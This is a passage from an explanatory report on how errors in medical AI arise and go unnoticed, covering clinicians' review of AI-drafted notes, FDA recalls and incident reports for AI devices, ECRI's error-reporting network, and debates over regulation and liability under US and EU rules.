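| Additions that the record didn't support | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

An abbreviation can be expanded wrongly and still read well. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. A doctor reading quickly may miss the error because the disease is familiar, whereas an invented symptom is more likely to seem out of place. Ahmed and colleagues found that language models also tended to miss errors in notes with many abbreviations, so having software check the draft may not catch these mistakes.

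The missed errors don't appear to have been very dangerous. Reviewers found no serious discrepancies in the 117 final records, and families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. But only 58 of the records were drafted by AI, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be about 5%. The trial took place at one hospital, left out nearly a quarter of the children it had randomised, and didn't follow patients' health after discharge.

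Other studies suggest that editing helps in some ways and harms in others. In a South Korean study reported in the urgent care journal JUCM, six emergency doctors produced notes for 50 cases. The AI drafts they edited scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for the notes they wrote themselves. But the edited drafts scored lower for completeness than the unedited ones (4.23 compared with 4.34), so the doctors may have removed some useful information. The doctors wrote their own note on each case before editing the draft, which probably made errors easier to notice than in ordinary work.

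Careful review also takes time, which reduces the benefit of using AI. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster on average, but the confidence interval runs from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. They took longer on referrals. A department that introduced AI to save time may therefore pressure doctors to review less carefully.

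Explanations from the software don't necessarily make doctors more careful. In the MEDLEY paper, Abtahi and colleagues cite research showing that very persuasive explanations can increase automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when it is wrong.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how well doctors review AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often change names, drug doses and details of tests, but a list of changes can't include the errors they overlooked. To measure those, a hospital has to compare both the AI draft and the final document with the patient's record, as the trial in the children's emergency department did. It could also insert known errors into practice drafts and count how many of them doctors find. For abbreviations, a simpler solution may be to have the software leave them as the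 doctor typed them.

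## How often are patients harmed, and who must find the flaw?

Nobody knows how often data flaws in medical AI harm patients. The available records count recalls and reported incidents but not the patients each device was used on, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. They also rarely show whether a problem came from the training data, wrong inputs or something unrelated to AI, such as a broken part.

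### Recalls of AI devices

In the US, a recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or the removal of a product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the Food and Drug Administration's recall database for 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. It found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers gave the following causes for all but two of the recalls.

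| Cause according to the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

A flaw in the training data would probably appear in the first row, along with loose sensors and ordinary programming mistakes, because the categories don't separate them.

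Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. The 43.4% is a share of recalls. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall that early, and about 94% had none.

Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no published clinical testing as for other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also linked missing information about clinical studies to more recalls, although its 903 devices probably include many of the same ones. Neither result proves that testing prevents recalls, since a company that skips clinical studies may be less careful in other ways.

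Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But large companies tend to sell more units, so more users have a chance to notice a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

Recall counts may also miss fixes for data flaws. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that the manufacturer hadn't classified as recalls. A developer who discovered wrong labels in the training data and retrained the model could release the new version as a routine update, and the flaw would not appear in the figures.

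### Reports of injuries and malfunctions

The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. At least 115 (about 8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own.

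Other incidents reach the database late or not at all. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of medical devices in general, which found that late and incomplete reports from manufacturers led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

The most serious allegations in the Reuters investigation concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021, the company Acclarent added machine learning that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 afterwards. By November 2025, the reports described injuries to at least 10 people. Most of the reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

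Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery are suing, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries.

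Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25, but the rise could have several explanations. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. The software update could also have introduced an ordinary programming error. Even if the learned part of the system did mislead surgeons, the public reports don't show whether flaws in its training data were the cause.

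At least 16 other reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 cases and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" explained some incidents, but it declined to explain every case in full.

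These monitors sit under the skin and send heart recordings to a computer, where the AI removes alerts it considers false. Medtronic reported in 2023 that a new version removed 88.2% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, and kept 99% of the true ones. At that rate, the AI would remove about 1 in every 100 true alerts. A patient with frequent episodes would probably trigger another alert, but someone with a single episode might not. Clinics are unlikely to report such errors, because they may never see the alerts that the software removed.

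### Why one injury rarely reveals a data flaw

An investigator can't trace an injury to the training data without seeing the data. Medtronic (2024) developed its heart monitor AI with its own database of more than one million recorded episodes. A cardiologist who finds a missed rhythm can't look up how the company labelled similar recordings. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but the public may still learn little. In the TruDi cases, a court order kept Reuters from reviewing the material behind one patient's claims.

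It is hard to tell from an error alone whether flawed data caused it, because people make the same mistakes without AI. Surgeons sometimes injure arteries, and doctors sometimes overlook an abnormal heart rhythm or prescribe the wrong dose. An investigator could enter the patient's correct data into the same version of the model to see whether the error persists. If it does, wrong inputs were not the only cause. But the investigator would still need the training data, and ideally a second model trained without the suspected flaw, to tell whether that flaw caused the error.

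Harm is also hard to see when it is spread over many hospitals. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, and a flaw in its training data makes it miss a total of 400 patients a year from one subgroup. Without an alert, 120 of these patients die, compared with the 80 who would have died with one. The flaw causes 40 deaths a year, an average of 0.4 per hospital.

If each hospital normally has about 100 deaths a year from the condition, that number typically varies by about 10 by chance, so no hospital would notice the extra deaths. The total across all 100 hospitals is about 10,000 and typically varies by about 100, which is also enough to hide the 40 extra deaths. They become visible only if someone combines the hospitals' data and looks at the subgroup separately, where 120 deaths instead of the expected 80 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

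Even then, no family could tell whether the flaw caused their relative's death. Of the 120 patients who died, 80 would have died anyway, so the chance that the missing alert caused any particular death is 40 in 120, or one in three. A court that asks whether the flaw more likely than not caused the death would reject all 120 claims.

### A reporting network for AI errors

In August 2026, ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, extended its reporting network to cover AI errors explicitly. Doctors, nurses and hospitals can report an error for free and in confidence, even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

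Such a network could connect incidents that the hospitals involved see as unrelated. But reporting is voluntary, and ECRI can't turn reports into a rate without knowing how often people use each tool. It also can't investigate errors that nobody notices. According to ECRI, no central system in US healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

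ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was too small, and its respondents too specialised, to estimate how common such errors are across US healthcare.

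### What regulators require

In the US, nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer compares its product with one already on sale. The process doesn't require a prospective study in patients, and the earlier product may not have used AI at all. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had assessed just three by outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

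The FDA's advice on training data is mostly non-binding. The guiding principles described earlier are only recommendations, and TechTarget notes that the guidance on AI devices the agency completed in late 2024 is also non-binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, so more guidance may follow.

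The FDA also has fewer experts to examine the evidence that companies submit. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit left or lost their jobs in 2025. These scientists had tested devices in different clinical situations and checked whether performance declined over time. The health department said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

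Some medical AI doesn't go through this process. Epic's first sepsis model had no FDA clearance, so only the hospitals that used it were responsible for checking it, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the US hospital group MedStar Health, told HealthDay (2026) that no federal safeguard exists to vet AI scribes. In England, where the medicines regulator has not classified scribes as medical devices, Stanciuc reports that no national body oversees them.

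European law goes further. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also suit the groups of people the system is meant for. This matters because a dataset with a low overall error rate can still have many wrong labels in one subgroup, as in the earlier example of 100,000 records.

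Developers don't have to comply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is meant for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

The Act also gives duties to hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk AI. Cognizant explains that Article 26 requires them to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs could help an investigator reconstruct what the model received and produced, but a hospital might delete them before a missed cancer comes to light.

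### Who is responsible?

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, wants developers and hospitals to share responsibility for clinical AI. Its guidance of 13 October 2026 recommends assigning accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). A separate liability framework, released on 29 October, divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. It also criticises indemnification clauses, which a vendor can use to pass the cost of a claim to its customer (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

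On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a stronger position. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that if a defective AI product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the doctor. The AMA will also campaign for laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice.

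The AMA has an interest in reducing doctors' liability, but its principle that responsibility should match control fits what each party can check.

| Party | Flaws it is best placed to find | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Wrong labels, shortcuts and missing subgroups in the training data | How each hospital enters and converts its data |
| Hospital | Wrong units, late or missing inputs, poor results among its own patients | The training data |
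| Doctor | An output that doesn't fit the patient | The training data, and patients for whom no alert appeared |

Others divide responsibility differently. The AMA told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, would make the doctor solely liable for harm. A health law professor at Harvard was surprised by the emphasis on doctors and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. In October 2026, the federation convened a group to write new recommendations on clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

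Professional guidance of this kind doesn't bind anyone. Even if lawmakers adopted the AMA's position, a patient would still have to show that the product was defective, which is difficult without access to the training data.

### The dispute over stricter duties

US rules introduced under President Biden provide for "model cards", which let doctors look up how an AI tool was developed and tested, including the data used to train it. The Trump administration has proposed dropping the cards. According to HealthDay, regulators say few people used them, and the administration expects fewer requirements to increase innovation and competition. The American Hospital Association and the American College of Physicians want to keep the information available because they think a lack of transparency could undermine trust and safety.

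A model card would reveal only some data flaws. It could show that a model used the cost of care as its label, that antibiotics were among its inputs, or that only 2.7% of its images came from one type of machine, but it would not show that staff had recorded 300 sick patients as healthy.

Testing is also disputed. Tinglong Dai, who worked on the recall study with Lee, calls on regulators either to require proper human studies before approval or to let approvals expire without evidence that the device works (university news release, quoted in Optometry Times, 2025). Testing at each hospital would catch different problems, such as incorrect unit conversions, but small hospitals may lack the staff and patients to do it well.

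Opponents argue that such duties slow down useful products. Ryan Howells, whose firm advises digital health companies, told HealthDay that federal regulations are the biggest obstacle to clinical innovation and that the old rules put too much burden on suppliers of electronic records. Delays can keep doctors from using tools that save them time. In a study of five hospitals, doctors who used AI scribes the most saved more than half an hour of work a day, although a separate comparison of 11 scribes found that their notes were generally worse than notes written by people.

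Whether a test is worth the delay depends partly on how long a flaw would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose a typical new sepsis tool would save 20 lives a year, and testing it takes six months. The delay then results in 10 deaths per tool. Suppose also that one tool in ten has a flaw that kills 40 people a year, and that the test would find it. If hospitals would otherwise notice the flaw after a year, testing prevents an average of 4 deaths per tool, fewer than the 10 caused by the delay. If the flaw would stay hidden for five years, testing prevents an average of 20.
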